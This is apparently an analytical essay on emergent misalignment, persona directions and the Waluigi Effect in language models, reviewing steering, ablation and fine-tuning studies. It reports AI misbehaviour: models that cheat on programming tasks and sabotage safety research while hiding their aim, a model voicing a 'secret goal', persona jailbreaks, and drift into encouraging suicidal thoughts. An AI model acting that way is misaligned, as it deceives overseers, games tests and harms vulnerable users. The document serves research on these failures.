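| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% (random subspace) |
| Remove it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | none needed |

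Removing the subspace from the activations only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by 36% (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. So the subspace seems to matter more for learning the misaligned behaviour than for expressing it later, although Nadaf notes that the later intervention might just be weaker.

The subspace also overlapped with a direction for acting as an assistant, so removing it might have worked by disrupting the assistant in general. Nadaf tested this by first taking out the overlap, and the rate was still 0.0%.

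### Why the weight gradient made no difference

The gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the training loss fastest. Removing the subspace from the gradient stops training from changing the weights in ways that write directly into the subspace. This had no effect, while the seemingly similar step of removing the subspace from the activations eliminated misalignment.

Fine-tuning could strengthen the reckless persona even if no weight update writes to its direction directly. Suppose the activation has two numbers, and the first measures the persona. One layer produces (1, 1), and a later layer adds half of the second number to the first, making it 1.5. If fine-tuning raises the second number from 1 to 5, the first becomes 3.5 after the later layer. Restricting the gradient to block direct updates to the first number wouldn't have prevented this increase, but setting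 that number to zero in the later layer's output removes it, however it arose.

Nadaf's other measurements are consistent with this. Only about 0.3% of the total change to the weights during fine-tuning wrote directly into the subspace. When training used only the part of the gradient that wrote into the subspace, misalignment still reached 11.5%. Writing directly into the subspace can therefore cause misalignment, but is not necessary for it.

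The activation experiment trained seven types of weight matrix, while the gradient experiment trained only two. Each experiment had its own baseline, so the individual results are sound, but the contrast between them is less clear than it looks in the table.

A bigger problem is that removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the task. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice it was training on fell from 0.90 to 0. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice about sports has nothing to generalise to other topics. The experiment shows that misalignment didn't form without the subspace, but it can't show that the model generalises from one topic to others through the subspace. Nadaf suggests that the subspace may partly represent being a reckless adviser, which seems likely because the prompts contrasted reckless speakers with careful ones.

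It is also unclear when the subspace formed, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already finished chat training. The OLMo results make it plausible that the subspace formed during pretraining, but they come from a different model and a different kind of vector.

### Steering away can backfire

Fine-tuning a model while subtracting a direction that carries a bad behaviour can make that behaviour worse instead of preventing it. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random vectors instead gave rates below the baseline on average at both sizes. Each result held in three separate training runs.

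This probably happens because training compensates for the shift. Suppose the training data favour a score of 3 along the direction. If researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the weights have to supply 5 to reach that score, and the model scores 5 once the subtraction stops. If researchers add 2 instead, the weights need to supply only 1. Chen and colleagues had already used addition during training to prevent models from acquiring traits.

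Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, removing the subspace, as Nadaf did, sets the activation's component in that subspace to zero regardless of how much the weights contribute. Increasing that contribution during training therefore has no benefit.

Drake and Eberstadt also added the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning a model on insecure code, and this caused no more misalignment than adding a random direction. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training isn't enough to make it misaligned. But the compensation argument predicts the same result even if the direction fully accounts for misalignment, because the weights don't have to change to produce a direction that is already being added. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a single direction explaining misalignment.

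### Intrinsic guardrails

Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, report an effect that seems to have the opposite sign. They mapped personality directions, including the Big Five and traits such as evil and sycophancy, in aligned models and in harmful fine-tuned versions of them, and found that the map hardly changed. Ablating the "Evil" vector, or a more general vector for good and bad social qualities, raised misalignment above 40%, although one would expect removing evil to reduce it. Amplifying either vector brought misalignment below 3%.

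Ablation treats v and −v alike, so its result can't depend on which end the researchers labelled "evil". The position of zero might explain it. If zero lies closer to the hostile end than the replies do, ablation moves them towards that end and makes them worse, as in the earlier example with kind and cruel replies. If amplifying means multiplying the component along the direction, it moves the same replies further from the hostile end and makes them better, whichever end is labelled "evil".

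If amplifying instead means adding the vector, the result looks more like the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found, which detect a concept but steer the model away from it. Either way, Wang and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with this one, because they subtracted a fixed amount of a different vector. Together, the two studies are a good reason not to use a vector's name to infer what ablating it will do.

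Aneja and colleagues also found that vectors from the original chatbot could control misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They infer that harmful fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of personality intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) similarly concludes that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice did not rotate its honesty direction. The fine-tuning raised the model's misalignment from 0% to 40.7%, and adding an honesty vector from the original model lowered it to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

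A vector that still steers a model may be far from the model's current direction for that trait. In OLMo, vectors at about 73 degrees to the final ones still steered the finished model. In the Llama experiment, steering raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46% to at least 75%, well above the original model's 56%, but about half of the misalignment remained. If misalignment were just the negative end of honesty, making the model more honest than the original should have removed more of it.

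### One direction or several?

Wang and colleagues found ten features that could control misalignment. Apart from the toxic persona feature, most had more to do with sarcasm or fiction than with toxicity, including features for sarcastic bad advice, satire and scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. No single feature reproduced the pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

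Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions from four kinds of training data. They first rescaled the activations so that directions in which all activations vary a lot wouldn't dominate. The insecure-code and medical-advice directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the insecure-code training with different random seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the low values. But the rescaling makes a big difference, lowering the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

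This result differs from the 0.90 that Nadaf reported for models trained on similar data, but the two studies measured different things. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations, while Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned replies with aligned ones. They also used a different model size and rescaled the activations, so no one can yet say which difference matters most.

Drake and Eberstadt also built an "evil" vector by Chen and colleagues' method, without any data from misaligned models. Adding it to the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen raised misalignment to 11.5%, while adding the direction from the insecure-code model at the same strength produced none in 800 replies. But the medical model's misalignment didn't depend on the evil vector. Ablating that vector left misalignment at 27%, compared with 10% when they ablated the model's own direction.

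*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, offers an explanation that needs no persona. A model's features overlap, so if the feature for a narrow task has a cosine of 0.3 with a harmful feature, strengthening the first by 1 unit also strengthens the second by roughly 0.3. This could explain why the effects of training spread to nearby features, but it would still have to explain why the same insecure code has much less effect when the request mentions a security course. The persona account explains this easily, since a teacher has an innocent reason to ask for bad code.

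In Nadaf's own data, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more at the first step of training than the same code with an educational purpose did, but ordinary chat data pushed it further than either. After training, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain version. The behaviour of this smaller model therefore didn't show the contrast that makes the persona account attractive in GPT-4o.

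### Did training change a sign?

If ablating a direction restores good behaviour, the misaligned model's bad behaviour depended on the activation's component along that direction. This doesn't show that fine-tuning added that component or reversed its sign. Suppose an activation scores 2 along the direction both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes a later layer so that this score leads to cruel text. Ablation would set the score to zero and stop the cruelty, even though fine-tuning had not changed the activation.

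In a true change of sign, the original model would have a clearly negative score relative to a neutral point, the fine-tuned model would have a positive one, and little else would have changed. Wang and colleagues' evidence can't show this, because their TopK autoencoder doesn't allow negative coefficients. They measured a feature becoming more active, so "turned up" describes the result better than "flipped". Subtracting the feature from a misaligned model then turns the feature back down. Their misalignment score also can't fall below zero, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become unusually kind.

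Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of the movement during fine-tuning lay along the misalignment direction. Using insecure code as training data, they compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and trains small additions to the weights. The results for the 32-billion-parameter chatbot follow.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine of the movement with the misalignment direction |
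|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.4% | +0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The cosine between the movement and the direction was 0.11, so only about 1% of the movement, by squared length, was along the direction. If training had only flipped a sign, the cosine would have been 1, so fine-tuning must have changed more than that. The 1% may still matter a lot, since more than half of the movement was back towards the model before chat training, and this happened whether or not the code was secure.

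The sign of the movement is uncertain. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the measurement on text unrelated to misalignment, the LoRA cosines were also slightly negative. The model trained on insecure code still moved less in the negative direction than the one trained on secure code, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the sign of either cosine.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about the phenomenon. Narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment in its experiments, but the model's internal changes swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Some of the apparent ease of realigning models also came from the training data, and models became susceptible again once the researchers corrected for this. Nadaf fairly objects that the evidence on internal changes lacks a random baseline, but some results may still depend on details such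 as the length of the training answers.

Wang and colleagues' realignment experiment may be the best evidence that training doesn't turn a trait fully on or off. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Its toxic persona feature also remained more active than in the original GPT-4o, which means its activations were still shifted along that feature's direction even though its answers to the test questions were nearly back to normal.

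## Does a whole personality flip? The Waluigi argument and its limits

The fine-tuning experiments moved models along a few directions. An earlier, bolder idea is that a chatbot's whole personality can flip into its opposite. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games.

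### Nardo's case for the opposite

Nardo treats a language model as a weighted mixture of all the characters who might be speaking, and a prompt changes the weights. Suppose a prompt introduces Bob, who says he hates croissants. Bob might mean it, or he might be a croissant lover in a dystopian novel, hiding his tastes from the breakfast police. Both fit the prompt, so both influence what the model writes next. Nardo calls the sincere character a luigi and the pretender a waluigi, and gives three reasons to expect waluigis:

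- **Rules appear where people break them.** If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, someone there has probably been discussing them.
- **Traits are complex, but their signs are simple.** It takes a lot of information to define politeness or deceit, and very little to say whether a character has more or less of it.
- **Stories pair heroes with villains.** In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and live simply, so a reader can half predict Cruella de Vil, who hates dogs and wants fur.

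Nardo considers these three arguments to be forms of one explanation, but they support different conclusions. The argument about rules leads to a rebel, who Nardo says need not be evil. The argument about stories leads to a second character, not to a change in the hero. Only the argument about signs implies that one personality turns into its mirror image.

To illustrate that argument with numbers, suppose a character has 20 traits, and each takes 30 bits of information to define and one more bit for its sign. Specifying the character takes 620 bits. Once the traits are defined, specifying the opposite character takes at most 20 more bits.

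However, the description gets shorter by the same amount for every other combination of the 20 signs, and there are just over a million of them. If each sign had an independent 10% chance of flipping, exactly one would flip 27% of the time, and all 20 would flip about once in 10²⁰ tries. A complete reversal is likely only if something makes the signs flip together. Models also learn what politeness is during pretraining, so training a chatbot to be polite may not make rudeness much easier to specify. Nardo partly anticipates this by suggesting that a character's probability under the model matters, not the length of its description.

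### Do chatbots drift towards the villain?

Nardo also conjectured that the longer a conversation runs, the more likely a chatbot is to become a waluigi and stay one. A luigi is sincerely polite and wouldn't suddenly turn hostile, so one hostile line rules it out. Polite lines never rule out a waluigi, because it could be pretending. Nardo's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) of early 2023, which turned hostile in some conversations and didn't turn friendly again in the examples Nardo had seen.

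Commenters on Nardo's post replied that polite lines are still evidence for the luigi. Suppose a luigi always writes A, a waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. After ten As, the probability of the waluigi is 1 in 1,025. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the waluigi's starting probability.

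Other commenters defended the conjecture by pointing out that models have limited memory. If the model takes into account only the last ten letters, the probability of the waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025. If a waluigi also keeps writing B once it has started, the model will eventually write only B, with a 50% chance of switching within about 1,400 letters. But with a memory of 100 letters, the probability of the waluigi could fall below 1 in 10³⁰, and the switch would practically never happen.

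The conjecture therefore works only if the waluigi almost never slips out of polite behaviour, so that such behaviour is only weak evidence against it. Nardo replied that these waluigis are the ones to worry about, because training has already removed those that slip more often. Nardo also conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", since a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

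Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies, can't remove a waluigi that behaves well while raters are watching. A commenter objected that a character who behaves well and later rants about toaster ovens would earn the same ratings. Unless such a character affects the replies during training, the ratings don't strengthen it relative to a sincere one. So Nardo gave a reason a waluigi might survive training, but not a reason training would make it stronger.

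Another commenter suggested a mechanism closer to a change of sign. Suppose a circuit's output depends on an internal value that is always positive during training. Training would strengthen good behaviour for positive values and never test negative ones, so an unusual prompt that made the value negative might produce the opposite behaviour. As partial support, the commenter had trained a small agent to balance a pole, with an extra input, and the agent became incompetent when that input was far from its training value. A reply pointed out that this isn't a reversal, since a villain would have to be good at doing the wrong thing.

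### The Luigi vector

*Paper Review* (2025), a blog post about emergent misalignment, illustrates the argument about signs with arithmetic. It describes Luigi with a list of numbers from −1 to +1, including +0.7 for goodness and −0.8 for bravery. Writing the list takes a lot of work, but multiplying it by −1 takes almost none and gives Waluigi. The post suggests that it might therefore be easier for a model to become evil in every way than to become an otherwise good character who lies.

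The Waluigi argument comes with caveats in its footnotes. A real model has many layers of matrices, not one personality vector, and no single number in it represents moustache quality. A flip can also be explained without vectors, since a model has to learn what a lie is to learn what honesty is, and its training text contains many evil-twin characters.

The biggest problem with the analogy is that the minus sign also reverses traits other than goodness. In the table, goodness, moustache, love of green and bravery come from the post, and the other three traits are invented. The last column assumes that honesty changes by 0.6 for each unit of goodness and that the other traits don't depend on goodness.

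| Trait | Luigi | Everything × −1 | Only goodness reversed | Goodness reversed, honesty follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | +0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Honesty | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.24 |
| Moustache quality | +0.999 | −0.999 | +0.999 | +0.999 |
| Love of green | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Bravery | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Speaks English | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Skill at repairs | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

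Multiplying every trait by −1 produces a brave character with a bad moustache who can't speak English or fix a pipe. A convincing villain is more like the one in the last column, a skilled, fluent plumber who is no longer good or honest. Misaligned models also tend to keep their abilities. *Paper Review* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks tried to sabotage safety research and hid its aim from the user, which takes planning and fluent English.

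In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found that the main components of persona accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Most of the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Negating the whole activation would reverse these too, as in the earlier worked example, so reversing one or a few axes is a better model of a change in character.

A personality's opposite also depends on which axes change. The opposite of a strict teacher could be a lenient teacher or an unruly pupil, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

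### Why bad traits arrive together

Several bad traits often appear at once even if only a few axes change, in large part because traits are correlated. The directions for desirable traits tend to point the same way inside models, so a shift away from kindness should also reduce honesty, without changing unrelated traits.

Multiplying a whole personality by −1 would change every trait by twice its starting value, so the strongest traits would change most, even those irrelevant to the training. If the change instead spreads through correlations between traits, each trait changes according to how it correlates with whatever the training targeted. A model that became malicious and also stopped speaking English would therefore support the sign change, while one that became malicious, deceitful and sarcastic but remained fluent would support correlations.

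However, the explanation has to include what the behaviour implies about the speaker. A fixed table of correlations can't explain why the same bad code has different effects depending on who asked for it and for what reason.

### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training changes the probabilities of different versions of one of them, the Assistant. Each training example raises the probability of versions that would have given that answer and lowers the probability of versions that wouldn't.

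For example, suppose the model starts with a probability of 98% for a careful Assistant, 1% for a malicious one and 1% for a sarcastic one. The careful version writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and the other two do so half the time. After two examples of such code, the probability of the careful version falls to about 2%, and the others rise to 49% each. If the user had requested insecure code, all three would probably have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Real training takes many more examples and doesn't perform this exact calculation, but the example shows how bad traits can appear together and why it matters whether the user asked for the code.

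The Anthropic experiment fits this account. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but stopped doing the other bad things. Marks and colleagues call this inoculation prompting and compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

The account doesn't treat exact opposites as special. In the example, the sarcastic Assistant gains as much as the malicious one, which fits the satire and sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues found in misaligned models. Marks and colleagues describe another case that is even harder to explain as a reversed direction. When someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its "secret goal", the model went on to give the goal as making paperclips. That is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, not the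 opposite of helpfulness.

The closest thing to a real Waluigi is in an experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite. A model trained to answer like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2* behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film. This is good evidence that training a model towards a good character can make a related villain easy to elicit. It is weaker evidence that every good character has such a villain, because the evil Terminator already existed in the films and has the same body, voice and skills as the good one.

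The account's main weakness is that it is hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then that it was correct, which most people wouldn't do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but if strange behaviour can be explained as a failed simulation, few observations could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

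### What lies opposite the Assistant

Lu and colleagues had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. For each model, they averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of those role averages from the average for the model's ordinary replies. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It closely matches the direction along which the roles vary most, and the order of the roles along that direction was very similar in all three models.

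The roles at the far end include bards, tricksters, hermits and ghosts, rather than the evil assistant we might expect if personalities flipped as a whole. Steering far in that direction produced mystical, theatrical prose in Gemma and Llama, and often an invented human life story in Qwen. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, its answer without steering named its developer, but its answer with steering described being born in São Paulo.

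A full reflection would not do much more, because the Assistant is closer to the middle of the other axes. It is 3% of the way from one end of the range of roles on the main axis, and between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer end on the next nine. Reflecting it across the middle of each range would move it almost the whole length of the main axis but much less along the others. The result would be very unlike an assistant, but not necessarily wicked.

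The axis is related to harm. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer one question in a role and then gave it a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But demons complied more than angels even though both were about equally far from the Assistant, so distance along the axis doesn't show what kind of character the model has taken on.

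Steering towards the Assistant made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. To limit side effects, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum for the activation's score along the axis. If the minimum is 2, a score of −1 becomes 2 and a score of 4 stays at 4, whereas ordinary steering would change both. In two of the models, capping cut harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of ability.

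Lu and colleagues' conversations also partly test Nardo's conjecture about drift. Over as many as 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. If models got stuck at the far end, their previous position should matter a lot. But users' messages also depend on what the model has said, so the two influences are hard to separate.

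### Gateways to many behaviours

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that a small shift can change so much because trait vectors are gateway features, single directions that affect behaviour in nearly every context by giving access to many abilities and habits already in the weights. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it then chose Hitler as a dinner guest. Training on one command can't plausibly have taught the model to make that choice, so the behaviour must have been there already.

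Supporters of this view cite studies in which steering worked in a narrow band of middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones. This is what we'd expect if the direction has to be set before the model selects a behaviour. It doesn't show that one direction is enough, though, and the earlier evidence on different misalignment directions suggests that there may be several such directions.

A study by Gilg and colleagues makes it less likely that an evil persona is the ordinary one with its signs reversed. They found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the default assistant, activations score high along this direction for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona, phishing scores high. The direction still represents preference, so the model seems to reuse the same representation for both characters and change which tasks it applies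 to. This reuse would also explain how the evil persona keeps the default assistant's skills.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that some personas are stable regions that models tend to enter and stay in. Their best candidates are the Assistant, an evil persona, and one they call Aura, which claims to be conscious. To test what keeps a model in the Aura persona, they took a conversation in which Qwen had adopted it and edited the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, shifting them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited one always called itself a language model.

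This is good evidence that a persona partly persists because the model draws on its own earlier replies. Those replies may matter more than usual here because "Who are you?" gives the model little guidance, which could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that the latest message matters most. The experiment was small and covered one model.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts overlap a good deal. Persona selection is about what training favours, the Assistant Axis is about where the model ends up, and gateway features are about how the change spreads. The table shows what each implies for a model trained on narrow bad examples.

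| Account | Expected change | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole personality × −1 | Every trait reverses, including skills and neutral tastes | A fluent, capable villain |
| Persona selection | Characters who would give the bad answers become more likely | The same change whether or not the user asked for the bad answers |
| Assistant Axis | The default persona weakens, and the new one depends on other directions | Broad misalignment with no movement away from the Assistant |
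| Gateway features | A shift along one direction brings out many existing behaviours | Broad misalignment that no single direction can start or stop |

Persona selection also predicts that the villain depends on the characters in the training text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The other accounts are consistent with this result but don't predict it.

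Researchers could test whether personas are separate stable regions or points along a continuous axis by raising the steering coefficient slowly, lowering it again within the same conversation, and scoring several traits at every step. If personas are separate regions, many traits should change together once the coefficient passes a threshold, and they should not readily change back as it is lowered. If the space is continuous, traits should change at different points, with many stable mixtures in between.

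### A sign error in the reward

In one well-known case, a flipped sign did make a language model behave badly, but the sign was on the training reward, not on a direction in the model's activations. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the reward while researchers were training GPT-2 to write text that people rated highly. They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English.

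The fluency depended on a second sign. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the reward for a text y in response to a prompt x as

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is a score learned from the human ratings, ρ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β is a positive number. The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the new model close to the original and so keeps its text natural. The bug reversed the sign of R and also the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty was reversed twice and still worked as intended. The model therefore minimised r while staying close to ordinary English. Reversing only R would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural text and produced gibberish.

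*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the starting point. The ideal result is a model that gives each text a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The bug changes r to −r in this formula. Suppose the original model writes pleasant text 90% of the time, offensive text 10% of the time, and gibberish once in a million. Pleasant text scores 2, offensive text and gibberish both score −3, and β is 1. Offensive text falls to 0.07% with the correct sign but rises to 94% with the reversed one. Gibberish reaches only about 0.001% with the reversed sign because it was so rare to begin with.

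The formula resembles the algebra of the last layer, since changing the sign of r shifts the log-odds between any two texts by the same amount in the opposite direction. But negating a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so the result depends on what the model already represents in the negative direction. Reversing the reward changes the goal of training, which can then adjust the weights in any way that lowers the score. The model doesn't need to have stored "pleasant" and "explicit" as opposites. It produced explicit text because of the instructions to raters, and different instructions would have led to a different kind of text.

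The bug isn't an example of the Waluigi effect either. Nardo claims that training a model to be good makes it easier to turn bad, but this run rewarded bad text.

### Possible, easy and unprompted

"The model could become its opposite" can mean that the model can represent the opposite character, that someone can bring it out with little effort, or that it will appear on its own. There is strong evidence that models can represent opposite characters, since they can play demons as well as angels, and steering can bring out villains that nobody trained them to be. The evidence is weaker for traits without a clear opposite, and a model can play a villain without adopting its values. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona did not.

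A harmful character can be easy to reach, at least in the open models that Lu and colleagues tested. Jailbreaks that assigned a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of harmful question alone. But Nardo claims that good training makes the opposite *easier* to reach, and a high success rate after training doesn't show that. Researchers would have to compare the model before and after training, using the same effort to elicit the opposite each time. One commenter on Nardo's post proposed a blind test along these lines. Returning from a harmful character can also be easy, as the retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues showed.

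There is much less evidence that an opposite personality appears unprompted. The Bing episode is suggestive, but it is a set of anecdotes about one product, and commenters disagreed about how Microsoft had trained it. Emergent misalignment can appear without a prompt asking for it, but only after training that rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues did find harmful drift without a jailbreak. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama moved away from the Assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In other conversations, models ended up reinforcing delusions or supporting a user's isolation from other people. These failures are serious, but they look more like excessive agreement than a reversal of the assistant's values.
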